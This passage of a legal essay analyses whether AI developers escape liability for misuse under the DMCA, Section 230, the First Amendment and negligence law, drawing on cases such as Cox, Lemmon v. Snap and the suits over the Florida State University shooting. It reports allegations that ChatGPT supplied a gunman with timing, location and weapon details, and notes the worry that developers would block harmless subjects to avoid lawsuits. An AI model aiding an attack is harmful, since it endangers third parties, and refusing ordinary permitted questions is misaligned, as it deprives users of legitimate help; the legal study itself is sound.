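A company that enforced its rules as little as Cox did can still avoid paying damages if a statute blocks the claim. American internet law has two models for such a statute. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) gives online services a safe harbor from copyright damages if they take certain steps against infringement. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is closer to an immunity. It blocks claims that treat a service as the publisher of someone else's content, and it requires no precautions. Congress wrote both laws for services that carry or store what other people have made, so an AI company seeking either protection has to explain why its own model's output counts as other people's content.

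### What the DMCA requires

Section 512 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code protects four activities: carrying data, making temporary copies to speed up delivery, storing material for users, and linking to material, as a search engine does. To qualify for any of these protections, a service must adopt a policy of terminating repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances", tell its customers about the policy, and reasonably implement it. It must also accommodate the standard technical measures that copyright owners use to identify or protect their works.

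A service that stores users' material has further duties. Suppose a photographer finds her picture on a hosting site. She sends the site's registered agent a signed notice that identifies the picture and its location and states her good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized. The site must then remove the picture promptly. To avoid liability to the user who posted it, the site must also tell him about the removal. If he replies with a sworn statement that the removal was a mistake, the site restores the picture after 10 to 14 business days unless the photographer has sued him. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim in this process can be liable for the resulting damage.

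Even without a notice, the site loses protection if it leaves material up after learning that the material is infringing, or after learning facts that make the infringement obvious (known as red-flag knowledge). It also loses protection if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. But the statute doesn't require the site to look for infringement to keep its protection.

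These rules fit a company that stores users' files better than one whose model generates new files. The storage protection covers infringement "by reason of the storage at the direction of a user", and the protection for carriers requires that the material pass through unmodified. MiniMax could try to use the storage protection for a film clip that a user uploads to Hailuo. It would have more trouble with a clip that its model generates, because the company did more than store it.

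### The policy Cox did not follow

Cox lost the safe harbor even though it had a written policy on repeat infringers. BMG, a music publisher, sued Cox in 2014 over songs that Cox's subscribers had shared. The suit led to *BMG Rights Management (US) LLC v. Cox Communications, Incorporated* (2018), decided by the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia.

Under the policy, Cox considered terminating a subscriber after 13 notices, but a persistent infringer might never reach 13. Cox counted at most one notice per subscriber per day, stopped counting a copyright owner's notices once they passed a daily limit, and reset every subscriber's count after six months. A subscriber who drew two notices a month would reach 12 and then start again from zero.

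The most damaging evidence against Cox was its own emails. The manager of the team that handled violations told staff that after terminating a customer for infringement, they could reactivate him and restart his infringement count. He called this "an unwritten semi-policy" and said that the termination had satisfied the safe harbor, so Cox could collect a few more weeks of payments. From the start of the period covered by the suit until September 2012, Cox reactivated every subscriber it terminated for infringement.

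Then an employee wrote that "we now terminate, for real", but terminations fell from an average of 15.5 a month to fewer than one. Cox terminated 21 subscribers between September 2012 and October 2014, and at least 17 of them had paid late or used too much bandwidth. Over the same period it issued more than 500,000 warnings and temporary suspensions. Cox was strict about excessive bandwidth use, which could lead to termination after three strikes.

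Cox also deleted millions of notices from BMG's agent without reading them. Each notice asked the subscriber to pay $20 or $30 to settle, which gave Cox a reason to dislike them, but Cox never considered removing the demand and forwarding the rest.

Cox argued that a "repeat infringer" is someone whom a court has repeatedly found liable. The Fourth Circuit rejected this reading, partly because a threat of disconnection would hardly deter people if it applied only after they had lost several lawsuits. Cox also argued that it had terminated nobody else because the circumstances were not "appropriate". The court accepted that services need some flexibility, but Cox could not point to any criteria for when termination was appropriate. The emails suggested that Cox actually kept these customers for the revenue. When another complaint arrived about a customer who had already received a final warning,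 a manager ordered one more suspension instead of termination, noting that the customer paid over $400 a month.

The court concluded that Cox had never seriously carried out its rule on repeat infringers, and so had "essentially" no policy. It compared Cox's conduct with Cox's own rule and did not say how many subscribers Cox should have terminated. Cox had the burden of proving that it qualified for the safe harbor. A developer in the same position would need records of individual decisions, including the reasons for letting someone stay. This creates an awkward incentive, since a company that fully carries out a weak policy may look better than one that carries out most of a strict policy. The requirement that the policy be reasonable in practice only partly limits this incentive.

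Losing the safe harbor did not make Cox liable. The same court threw out BMG's $25 million verdict because the trial judge had wrongly told the jury that negligence was enough for contributory infringement.

### When the company encourages infringement

Gary Fung ran isoHunt and other websites that helped people find and download films through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system. In *Columbia Pictures Industries v. Fung* (2013), Judge Marsha Berzon upheld a ruling that he had induced infringement. The film studios also wanted a rule that no inducer can use the safe harbor. Berzon declined, reasoning that a company could conceivably encourage infringement and still have a policy of removing repeat infringers.

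Fung lost the safe harbor anyway, largely because of the same evidence that had proved inducement. He had personally helped users find and play recent, well-known films, so the infringement must have been obvious. His help also gave him substantial influence over what users did, which the court treated as control, and his advertising income depended on infringing traffic. Because he profited from infringement he controlled, he lost protection for all the infringement on his sites, not just for the films he had discussed with users.

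Fung replied that he had a "robust copyright compliance system", but he did not explain how it had handled the files in question, and the court gave the claim no weight. He had also removed pornography, which he disliked, and fake files, which annoyed his users. Berzon noted that this showed he could filter his sites when he chose to. An AI developer could face the same argument if its model reliably refused to criticize the company but readily drew other companies' characters.

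Under the ruling, a company that once encouraged infringement can still rehabilitate itself by actively discouraging it, so a bad launch campaign need not count against everything the company does afterwards.

### Does the safe harbor still matter?

When the record companies' suit reached the Supreme Court in 2026, Cox could not invoke the safe harbor, because the BMG ruling had already decided that Cox did not qualify for the period at issue. Cox still won because the record companies had not shown that it intended its service to be used for infringement.

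Justice Sotomayor objected that this made the safe harbor obsolete, because a provider has no reason to earn protection from a liability it does not face. She saw the DMCA as a bargain in which providers would take reasonable steps against infringement and in return would not have to deal with every instance of it. Cox's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that the safe harbor would do nothing under the rule Cox wanted. Providers that promote infringement would still face liability, but she thought the safe harbor was not meant for them, since they would be very unlikely to have a reasonably implemented policy against infringement.

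Justice Thomas answered that the DMCA creates defenses, not liability. Under the statute, a provider's failure to qualify for the safe harbor must not count against its argument that its conduct was not infringing. Congress therefore did not assume that every company outside the safe harbor had broken the law.

Thomas has the better argument about the text, but he doesn't really answer Sotomayor's point about incentives. She overstates it a little, because the ruling left vicarious liability unchanged, and the protection for carriers could still help an internet provider against a vicarious claim, since it has no condition about profiting from infringement. But a provider that spends money on a repeat-infringer policy now gets much less for it. Legislators who have proposed safe harbors for AI face the same problem, because companies will do the required work only if they would otherwise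 run a real risk of losing a lawsuit.

### Section 230 and the source of the content

Section 230 immunity applies to many of the state-law claims that injured people bring, but not to copyright claims or federal crimes. Justice Wiggins (2015), in *J.S. v. Village Voice Media Holdings, LLC*, set out three elements for the immunity. The defendant must provide or use an online service, the claim must treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of some information, and that information must come from someone else.

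That test does not depend on whether the company took reasonable care. In an early case, America Online won protection both for carrying a user's defamatory messages and for being slow to remove them. In another case, a 13-year-old girl told MySpace that she was 18, and a 19-year-old man found her profile, contacted her and sexually assaulted her. Her family argued that MySpace should have checked ages, but the federal appeals court in New Orleans held that section 230 barred the negligence claim, without requiring MySpace to show that it had enforced any rule about age.

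Plaintiffs usually get around section 230 by arguing either that the service helped create the content or that the claim concerns something other than publishing. *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008) is the leading example of the first approach. The website matched people looking for shared housing, and it required them to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, using answers it had written. The federal appeals court in California, the Ninth Circuit, held that the site had partly developed this allegedly discriminatory information. But it protected the site for what users wrote in an open comments box, because the site had only invited them to say something about themselves. The test that courts took from the case is whether the service materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. (Roommates.com eventually won in 2012, when the court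 decided that the housing law did not cover the choice of a roommate.)

*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), from the same court, shows the second approach. Three young men died in a car that had reached more than 100 miles an hour, and the parents of two of them sued Snap, the company behind Snapchat. The app had a filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo or video, and many users allegedly believed they would earn a reward for passing 100. The court allowed the negligent-design claim to proceed because it did not depend on anyone's post. Snap could have changed the filter without removing any messages. Snap had warned users not to use the filter while driving, though the parents said the warning had not worked. The warning was irrelevant to the section 230 question and could matter only later, when a court decided whether Snap had been careful.

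### Backpage's posting rules

The case against Backpage, a classified advertising website, raises the question of prohibitions most directly. Adults had advertised minors for sex on the site, and the minors sued its operators in Washington State. Their claims included negligence and sexual exploitation of children, according to Revision Legal's *Washington Court Denies Section 230 to Backpage*. Backpage had rules against explicit content, but the plaintiffs alleged that the rules were a pretext and that Backpage had designed them to help pimps write advertisements that looked lawful and would not attract the police.

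In 2015 the Washington Supreme Court voted 6–3 to let the victims' suit against Backpage continue. internetcases' *Washington Supreme Court keeps victims’ lawsuit against Backpage.com moving forward* reports that the majority wanted further investigation of Backpage's practices. The court was ruling on the complaint, so it did not find that Backpage's rules were a pretext. Proskauer's *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (2015) calls the decision notable because courts usually extended broad immunity even on unsympathetic facts.

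In a separate opinion agreeing with the majority, Wiggins wrote that section 230 barred any claim that Backpage was liable for publishing the pimps' advertisements. It did not bar the claim that Backpage had induced sex trafficking through its own rules, because that claim concerned the company's guidance to advertisers. He added that section 230 separately protects services that restrict objectionable material in good faith. This would cover honest rules, but the plaintiffs alleged that Backpage had acted in bad faith.

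According to the dissent, posting rules do not make a website the developer of its users' posts. *Subverting the Communications Decency Act*, a comment published by the *California Law Review*, similarly argues that the court's definition of content creation is too broad and would expose websites to costly litigation. That worry is reasonable, because nearly every service has content rules, and a plaintiff can easily allege that they were insincere. A court could limit the problem by requiring specific facts, such as an instruction to staff to reword an illegal advertisement instead of rejecting it.

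About six months later, the federal appeals court in Boston ruled for Backpage on similar allegations. In 2018 Congress amended section 230 to permit certain claims over sex trafficking, which settled part of the dispute for that crime but not for others. An AI company could face a version of the Backpage argument if it banned sexual images of real people but used its help pages to teach customers how to word such requests acceptably. Neglecting to enforce a ban is different, because neglect does not show that the company wrote the ban to help offenders.

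### Who created the chatbot's answer?

Section 230 defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information. If an AI developer is partly responsible for its model's output, the output is the developer's own content and section 230 doesn't protect the developer.

Developers can reasonably argue that the output comes from others, because the user decides what to ask for and the model learned to write from text by millions of other people. In Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023), Peter Henderson thought that a system designed to assemble pieces of third-party text, as Google does in its search snippets, might still have a plausible claim to immunity.

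The opposing argument is that the model composes sentences nobody else wrote. This argument is simpler and, for most chatbots, stronger. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 Supreme Court hearing about Google that section 230 would probably not cover generative AI. Section 230's two main sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, said much the same that year. These remarks don't bind courts, but they fit the statute's words "in part", which make it hard for a developer to claim immunity by pointing out that the user contributed too.

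The Roommates.com test gives sensible answers in particular cases. If a user types a false accusation against a neighbor and asks a chatbot to correct the spelling, the user has supplied everything that makes it defamatory. If a user asks an innocent question about a local doctor and the chatbot invents a criminal conviction, the defamatory content comes from the model. If a user uploads a classmate's photograph and asks for a nude version, the user supplies the idea and the photograph, but the model generates the nude body, which should be enough to make the developer partly responsible.

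Not all lawyers accept this. In *Defective by Design?*, Baldocchi writes that platforms offering generative AI receive section 230 protection, so courts usually limit claims over deepfakes to the individual offenders. The article cites a news report and the statute for this, but no ruling about a model's output. Baldocchi sees Ashley St. Clair's suit against xAI as a possible way around that protection because she alleges that Grok is a defective product. Under Lemmon, that theory could help her even if a court decided that the images were users' content. X may have a better section 230 defense for hosting a user's post than xAI has for generating the picture in it.

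Two early defendants did not rely on section 230: OpenAI, when the radio host Mark Walters sued it for defamation in Georgia, and Character.AI, a chatbot company, when Megan Garcia sued it over her son's suicide. Their choices are not precedents, but they suggest that the companies' lawyers thought other defenses were stronger.

Stanford HAI also reports Henderson's warning that section 230 may reward a hands-off approach to safety, because the more a developer shapes its model's answers, the more those answers look like the developer's own. This concern is real for a company that trains a model to take a particular position on a subject, but it seems weaker for refusals. Refusing to write a threat does not contribute to an unlawful threat, and section 230 separately protects good-faith efforts to restrict objectionable material.

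### The First Amendment defense

AI companies can also argue that the First Amendment protects their models' output. The amendment applies even when one private party sues another, because a court that awards damages for speech is using state power. The Supreme Court established this in *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), a libel case.

In *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, Tone (2026) defends AI developers on behalf of FIRE, a free-speech advocacy group. His main precedent is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, in which two people needed liver transplants after gathering and eating mushrooms that an encyclopedia had described as safe. The Ninth Circuit held that product liability law covers the physical book but not the ideas in it, and that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. Courts have similarly rejected claims that blamed suicides on the game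 Dungeons & Dragons or on an Ozzy Osbourne song. Tone argues that a chatbot's answer should be protected if it would have been protected in a book or in a conversation with a stranger. Otherwise, he says, developers would block whole subjects to avoid lawsuits, including harmless questions about medicine or home repair.

Overblocking is a real danger and the best reason for courts to be careful with claims about general information. But the analogy with a book is weaker when a user has told the chatbot what he plans to do. The encyclopedia's publisher gave every reader the same page and knew nothing about any of them. The foragers also chose to trust the book, whereas someone shot by a chatbot user made no such choice. *Winter* itself distinguished aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, and suggested that software might be similar.

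Tone accepts some limits. Courts have allowed claims against a magazine that printed a "gun for hire" advertisement and against the publisher of a detailed manual for contract killers. The manual's publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book. Tone also accepts that the First Amendment does not protect speech integral to a crime, such as coaching someone through the robbery of a particular bank. He responds that an AI developer usually does not know that its model is doing this. That is a fair point about intent, but a plaintiff alleging negligence would argue that the developer should have known.

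In federal litigation over the Florida State University shooting, a woman whose husband died in the attack argues that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The word "conduct" matters because courts are skeptical of plaintiffs who relabel a complaint about speech as one about conduct. A family that blamed the Netflix series *13 Reasons Why* for a girl's suicide said it was suing over the recommendation algorithm, not the show. The court ruled against the family because "Without the content, there would be no claim."

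Whether the widow can avoid that result may depend on what she says OpenAI should have done. A complaint that ChatGPT gave the gunman true information about weapons is hard to separate from the content of its answers. If she complains instead that OpenAI failed to act on what the gunman had typed, the relevant speech is his, and he has no right to have a company overlook evidence of a planned murder. She would still have to show that OpenAI had a duty to act and that acting would have helped.

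Courts have so far only partly settled whether AI companies are protected from liability. In May 2025, in Garcia's suit against Character.AI, Judge Anne Conway declined to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She let the company rely on its users' First Amendment right to receive speech, but allowed most of the claims to proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

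The same month, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in the Walters case, in which ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. OpenAI won partly because Walters could not meet the constitutional standard for defamation of a public figure, and partly because it had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong. The warnings helped because they affected how a reasonable reader would understand the answer. A rule forbidding users to generate fake nudes gives the woman depicted no comparable protection.

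The First Amendment defense also conflicts with section 230. A developer that claims the model's words as its own protected expression undermines its section 230 argument that the words came from someone else. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia used similar reasoning against TikTok, holding that its recommendations were its own expression and therefore outside section 230. A developer can reduce the conflict by relying on its users' right to receive information, which Henderson and his co-authors also consider a basis for protecting AI output. It would still have to explain terms of service that make users solely responsible for what the model writes.

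### What each model would reward in AI

If a legislature copied one of these statutes but applied it to harmful uses of AI in general, instead of copyright or users' posts, the developer's behavior would matter in very different ways depending on which statute it copied.

| What the developer does | Under a rule like the DMCA's | Under a rule like section 230 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans a use but never enforces the ban | Loses protection | No effect |
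| Closes repeat offenders' accounts | Must do this to qualify | No effect |
| Ignores a report about a specific image | Loses protection, at least for that image | No effect |
| Never looks for misuse | No effect | No effect |
| Encourages the forbidden use | Probably loses protection | May lose protection |
| Runs a model that composes the harmful content | Depends on which activities the law covers | Probably loses protection |

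The DMCA's approach would give companies a reason to read complaints, record their decisions and remove persistent offenders. A court could also check a company's policy against its conduct, as BMG's lawyers did when they compared Cox's policy with its emails. But the process starts with a notice, and the victim of a fake nude may not learn that the image exists until it has spread through her school. Deleting one copy would help her much less than stopping the model from editing her photograph again. A politician could also use false complaints to block satire.

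Open-weight developers could not meet the DMCA's main condition, because people who run a downloaded model have no account to close. A legislature would have to exclude such developers from the safe harbor or give them a different condition, such as testing the model for specified misuses before release.

Section 230's approach would let courts dismiss weak claims early, which matters most to small companies that can't afford a long lawsuit. But it would give a developer with good safeguards no more protection than one with none. If immunity still depended on who created the content, developers would also have a reason to present their models as tools that merely rearrange other people's words. The legislature could instead protect AI output no matter who created it, but then a company could fulfill a request that its own policy forbids, knowing exactly what the user intended, and still not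 be liable to the victim.

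## Would reasonable care or a safer design have prevented the misuse?

A developer that no statute protects may argue that it never wanted anyone to misuse its model. Cox won its copyright case with a version of that argument. The argument helps much less against negligence and product liability claims, which concern the developer's own carelessness or a danger in its product. If a hotel leaves room keys on an unattended counter and a thief uses one to steal a guest's jewelry, the guest can sue the hotel even though it didn't want the theft to happen.

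To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff has to prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable developer would have, and that the breach caused an injury the law compensates. A design-defect claim concerns the product rather than the developer's conduct, but courts often decide both kinds of claim by asking whether the company failed to adopt a reasonable, safer design.

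### The speed filter

On the night of 10 September 2015, Christal McGee allegedly drove into the back of Wentworth Maynard's car at 107 miles an hour. According to the complaint, she had told her passengers she was trying to reach 100 so she could post it on Snapchat. She was using the speed filter that also led to *Lemmon v. Snap* in California. Maynard was severely injured, and he and his wife sued McGee and Snap.

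Snap replied with two texts, both quoted in the Supreme Court of Georgia's *Maynard, et al. v. Snapchat, Inc* (2022). In the terms of use, users agreed not to use Snapchat "for any illegal or unauthorized purpose". According to Snap, users also saw a pop-up warning when they first opened the filter, which read "Please, DO NOT Snap and drive." The pop-up clearly warned of the relevant danger, but Snap's description doesn't establish that it ever appeared again. Because the filter measured the user's speed, Snap could presumably have made it stop working above some limit, though this would have annoyed train passengers.

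The trial judge dismissed the claim against Snap, partly because McGee had broken the terms and disregarded the warning. A divided appeals court also ruled for Snap, holding that a manufacturer's duty to design a reasonably safe product does not cover people injured by a third party's intentional misuse of the product.

Georgia's highest court reversed. It held that a manufacturer must use reasonable care in choosing among designs to reduce reasonably foreseeable risks, and that Georgia law has no blanket exception for misuse. In one earlier case it relied on, a woman had fallen against a ski machine that nobody was using, and the court had refused to make "use" a condition of the maker's liability. In another, a maker of asbestos-laden pipes owed a design duty to someone who had washed a pipe worker's clothes. The kind of use and the identity of the user help show what the maker could foresee,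 but neither settles whether a duty exists.

The Maynards alleged that Snap knew drivers were treating driving at 100 miles an hour as a game, knew of at least one earlier crash, and had designed its products to encourage such behavior. The court found the allegations sufficient, and it listed among them that Snap had warned users not to use the product while driving. The warning Snap offered as a defense therefore also helped to show that it had foreseen the danger. A plaintiff could use a specific clause in an AI usage policy the same way.

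The court ruled before hearing any evidence and took no position on whether Snap might still win without a trial. It left the argument about who caused the crash to the lower courts.

Snap had relied mainly on *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), in which a driver using FaceTime on an iPhone hit a family's car. The family argued that Apple should have locked the phone for drivers. A California appeals court rejected the claim because Apple had done nothing to induce reckless driving, and the court would not assume that iPhone owners ordinarily use their phones dangerously at the wheel. The Georgia court noted that the Maynards, by contrast, had alleged that Snap encouraged reckless driving.

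Most people use general-purpose chatbots harmlessly, as they do iPhones, and neither product's design rewards crime. But Apple's phone carried a video call without detecting what the driver was doing, whereas a man who asks a chatbot to help him threaten a former partner has typed his purpose into the product. Plaintiffs will probably have the strongest case when the request was harmful on its face, and the weakest when an ordinary question seemed sinister only after later events.

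In *Snapchat May Have a Duty Not to Design Dangerous Software*, the law professor Eric Goldman objects that the Georgia court's technical analysis buries the free speech issues, and that the ruling leaves everyone who runs an internet service uneasy about liability when criminals inevitably misuse its tools. The court partly answered the second objection by saying that a danger may be so unlikely that a company can reasonably ignore it. But a company that wins on that ground may have to pay for years of litigation first. The free speech objection is stronger for chatbots than for the speed filter, because making a chatbot safer often means changing its answers.

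### Careful design and calling the police

American law does not generally require people to control another person's conduct or to warn strangers about that person. The exceptions usually depend on a special relationship. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told his therapist that he meant to kill a young woman, and later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist in that position must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

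In the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting, OpenAI denies having a "special duty to warn" like that of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The plaintiffs include victims, relatives and the Province of British Columbia. OpenAI filed its motion to dismiss weeks ago, but a largely unredacted version became public only on 7 December, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026).

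The comparison with a therapist is imperfect. A therapist knows a few dozen patients well and is trained to judge whether they are dangerous, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and knows most of them only as accounts. But OpenAI's staff reviewed this account and discussed calling the police. The families might argue that a company that sets up a system for assessing threats must run it carefully. Courts sometimes impose a duty on someone who voluntarily undertakes to protect others, but usually only if carelessness increased the danger or somebody relied on the effort.

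Even if OpenAI had no duty to call the police, it could still have a duty to design its product carefully. Georgia's Supreme Court distinguished these duties in the Maynards' suit against Snap. The lower court had treated the suit as an attempt to make Snap control McGee, but the Supreme Court said the Maynards were only asking Snap to use care in designing its filter. In the Tumbler Ridge suits, the complaint that OpenAI did not alert the police concerns a duty to warn, while the claim that updates to ChatGPT in fall 2025 made violent content easier to obtain concerns the product's design. The argument about psychotherapists doesn't rebut the design claim.

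OpenAI disputes that claim on the facts, saying that ChatGPT refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, and that the plaintiffs have quoted her conversations selectively. These figures support OpenAI's argument that its safeguards often worked, but they don't include the number of harmful requests ChatGPT fulfilled. Each refusal to this one person was also a sign that something was wrong.

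IT之家 reports that, according to OpenAI, the attacker complained about the new version after a run of safety-focused replies and said she would switch to other AI tools, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. If that is right, the updated safeguards drove her away from ChatGPT months before the attack, and a better safeguard in one product might only have sent her to a competitor sooner.

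Negligence law also deals mainly with physical injury and property damage, and courts restrict claims for purely economic or emotional harm, which much AI misuse causes. A pensioner who loses her savings to a scam that a chatbot wrote has suffered an economic loss. A woman depicted in a fake nude may be deeply distressed without any physical injury. Unless a statute or another tort covers her case, either of them may lose because the court finds that the developer owed her no duty of care, even if the misuse was foreseeable and a safeguard would have been cheap.

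### When a warning is not enough

In product liability, a warning does not generally excuse a maker that could reasonably have designed the danger out. In the 1960s, however, the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, wrote that a seller could assume people would read and follow a warning, and that a product was not defective if it was safe for anyone who did. By 1998 the Institute had changed its position, and it now says that a safer design should take priority when it is reasonable and a warning would leave a significant part of the risk.

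The Texas Supreme Court adopted the newer view the same year in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez*. A mechanic tried to mount a 16-inch tire on a 16.5-inch rim, and it exploded. A prominent label on the tire forbade this and pictured a worker flying through the air. Although the mechanic would have been safe if he had obeyed the label, the court upheld the finding that the tire was defective because there was evidence that a stronger design would have prevented the explosion. A maker can foresee that people will forget warnings, misread them or take the risk anyway.

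The argument against a written AI prohibition is even stronger. A warning label works by telling people about a danger they would rather avoid. The mechanic didn't want the tire to explode. Someone who asks an image editor to undress a classmate already knows what he is doing and wants the result, so telling him that the policy forbids it gives him little new information. The classmate would heed a warning, but she isn't using the product and can't protect herself by reading one.

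A written prohibition can still have value. In Georgia, a court assessing a design weighs the effectiveness of warnings, along with the severity and likelihood of the danger and the feasibility, cost and potential harms of an alternative design. A developer could therefore test whether a notice works. If a message saying "this request breaks our rules, and we may suspend your account" made half of the users withdraw their requests, the notice would be a real safeguard. A sentence on page nine of the terms is unlikely to have that effect.

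Sometimes no reasonable alternative design exists. Any kitchen knife that can cut meat can also cut a person, so its maker doesn't have to redesign it. The developer of a translation model may be in the same position with fraud, because a scammer's letter and an honest letter can contain identical sentences. In that case, a ban on fraudulent use may be one of the few precautions available, and a court could fairly conclude that the developer did enough.

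### Putting numbers on a safeguard

In 1947, Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge owner should have kept someone aboard a barge that broke loose in New York harbor. Under his formula, leaving out a precaution is careless when B is less than P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the loss if the accident happens. For a precaution that only reduces the risk, the right comparison is between its burden and the part of the expected loss it would prevent.

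In a hypothetical example, misuse of a model causes an expected loss of $10 million a year. A safeguard would cost the developer $3 million and block lawful use worth $2 million, so its full burden is $5 million and it would break even by preventing 50% of the loss. If it prevented 60%, it would save $6 million, and leaving it out would be careless. If it prevented only 40%, it would save $4 million, and a reasonable developer could leave it out.

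By the same arithmetic, a usage policy affects whether the developer must add the safeguard only to the extent that the policy reduces misuse. Suppose the $10 million is the loss with no policy, and a policy that nobody enforces prevents 2% of it. The safeguard would save 60% of the remaining $9.8 million, or $5.88 million, and omitting it is still careless. If the developer instead backs the policy with prompt suspensions that prevent 20% of the loss, the safeguard would save 60% of the remaining $8 million, or $4.8 million, and the developer no longer has to add it.

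Whether the developer was negligent also depends on which alternative is considered. If a simpler filter would prevent 50% of the original loss at a total burden of $1 million, the developer should have adopted it. Replacing that filter with the 60% safeguard would save only another $1 million while adding $4 million to the burden. The plaintiff's lawyer will therefore look for a cheaper filter, while the developer's lawyer will prefer to discuss the expensive safeguard.

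Judges and juries rarely have such precise figures, and the best source for them is the enforcement record. If a court knows only that the annual loss is between $5 million and $20 million, a safeguard that prevents 60% of it would save between $3 million and $12 million, and the court won't be able to decide the case with the formula. The company usually has the data to narrow the range.

The formula also gives a dollar of loss the same weight no matter who bears it. Here the developer and its lawful users would bear the $5 million burden, while the $10 million loss falls on people who may get nothing from the model. Many people think it is worse to impose a risk on a stranger than to inconvenience a customer by the same amount. Juries can act on that intuition because judges usually instruct them on reasonable care rather than give them a formula. It is also hard to put a dollar value on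 a death or a schoolgirl's humiliation.

The safeguard also prevents less harm if the people it stops switch to another company's model. If half of them do, a 60% drop in misuse of this model means only a 30% drop in overall harm. But a court should be wary of letting every developer excuse itself by pointing to the others. If five companies each omit the same filter because users could switch to a competitor, the misuse continues, even though all five filters together would have stopped much of it.

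The formula addresses breach but not causation. Suppose a safeguard with a burden of $4 million would prevent 45% of a $10 million loss. Omitting it is careless, because it would prevent $4.5 million in losses. If misuse injures 100 people, the safeguard would have spared 45 of them, but it may be impossible to tell which 45. Each plaintiff normally has to show that the safeguard would more likely than not have spared her, and here the probability is only 45%, so all 100 could lose even though the developer was careless. If the safeguard would have spared 60 of them instead, all 100 might win, including the 40 it would not have helped. Logs reduce this problem because a developer can run the missing filter on the actual request and see whether it would have blocked it.

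### Is a chatbot a product?

A plaintiff who relies on strict product liability has to show that the case involves a product. The American Law Institute defines a product mainly as a tangible good sold commercially, but includes things like electricity when people buy and use them in a similar way. ChatGPT is intangible, OpenAI keeps running it after the customer signs up, and many people use it for free. These features make it look like a service, and courts judge services mostly by negligence.

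Developers can also cite *Winter*, the mushroom encyclopedia case, to argue that product liability doesn't cover ideas. In the Character.AI suit, Judge Conway let the product liability claims proceed so far as they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expression within it. That distinction works well for a missing age check but less well for a missing refusal, because the defect in that case is that the model produced certain words or pictures.

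The Georgia court called Snap a manufacturer and its app a product, but the appeal was about duty, so the decision is weak authority on this point. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive largely removes the dispute there by counting software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

Whether a chatbot is legally a product matters less for design claims in the United States than the effort spent on the question suggests. If a court rules that it is not a product, the plaintiff can usually still argue that the company designed or operated it carelessly. Georgia courts even use the same test, which weighs risks and benefits, for a careless design claim and a product design claim. The ruling would hurt the plaintiff more in states that let her win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer expects, because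 she would not have to prove there that the company was careless.

### The Florida State University suits

Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, died in the Florida State University shooting, sued in federal court in Tallahassee in May 2026. Her *Complaint* (2026) names OpenAI, its affiliates and Phoenix Ikner, the student accused of the shooting, as defendants. Other victims have sued separately, including Reese Gourley, who survived the shooting (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

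*Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026) reports that state authorities had already disclosed that ChatGPT gave the gunman information about timing, location, a gun and ammunition. Joshi alleges that Ikner's questions, taken together, gave reason to worry that he was planning to harm people, possibly at his own university (CyberScoop). Her lawyers claim that OpenAI built a product that could not or would not push back harder, and that Ikner used it as a "co-conspirator" (News From The States). She is suing for negligence, gross negligence, and negligent and defective design.

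OpenAI denies wrongdoing, again arguing that ChatGPT's answers were factual and public. In September it asked the court to dismiss Joshi's suit. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* summarizes two of its arguments: it could not have known what the shooter planned, and it had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting. Joshi, however, claims that OpenAI "knew this would happen", as Martin (2026) reports in *The widow of a man killed in a Florida mass shooting*.

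In a later motion against three of the suits, OpenAI argued that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The motions appear to be undecided, so no court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI owed these victims a duty.

The argument that OpenAI could not have known the plan is a good answer to a claim that it should have called the police about this man, but a weaker answer to a claim that its design was unsafe. Snap had never heard of McGee, and the Georgia court asked only whether Snap could foresee that kind of crash. Florida law will probably govern these suits, and Florida's leading case on duty, *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), is also fairly generous to plaintiffs. Under *McCain*, duty depends on whether the defendant's conduct created a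 foreseeable zone of risk. OpenAI forbids using ChatGPT for violence, so it will have trouble denying that it foresaw violent users in general. It can more plausibly deny that answering ordinary factual questions creates the risk.

The answers' public availability matters mainly for breach and causation. If anyone could find the same fact with one web search, refusing to give it would have inconvenienced many innocent people and might have delayed the gunman by no more than a minute. But this argument is weaker for the whole series of answers than for any one of them. A librarian does nothing odd by answering one question about campus opening hours. But if the same visitor asks a series of questions that together make sense only as preparation for an attack, the librarian has learned something about the visitor's intentions, which aren't public information.

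Joshi will therefore need to say what OpenAI should have built. The possibilities have different costs, and each would require different evidence about causation.

| Possible design | Cost to lawful users | What Joshi would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
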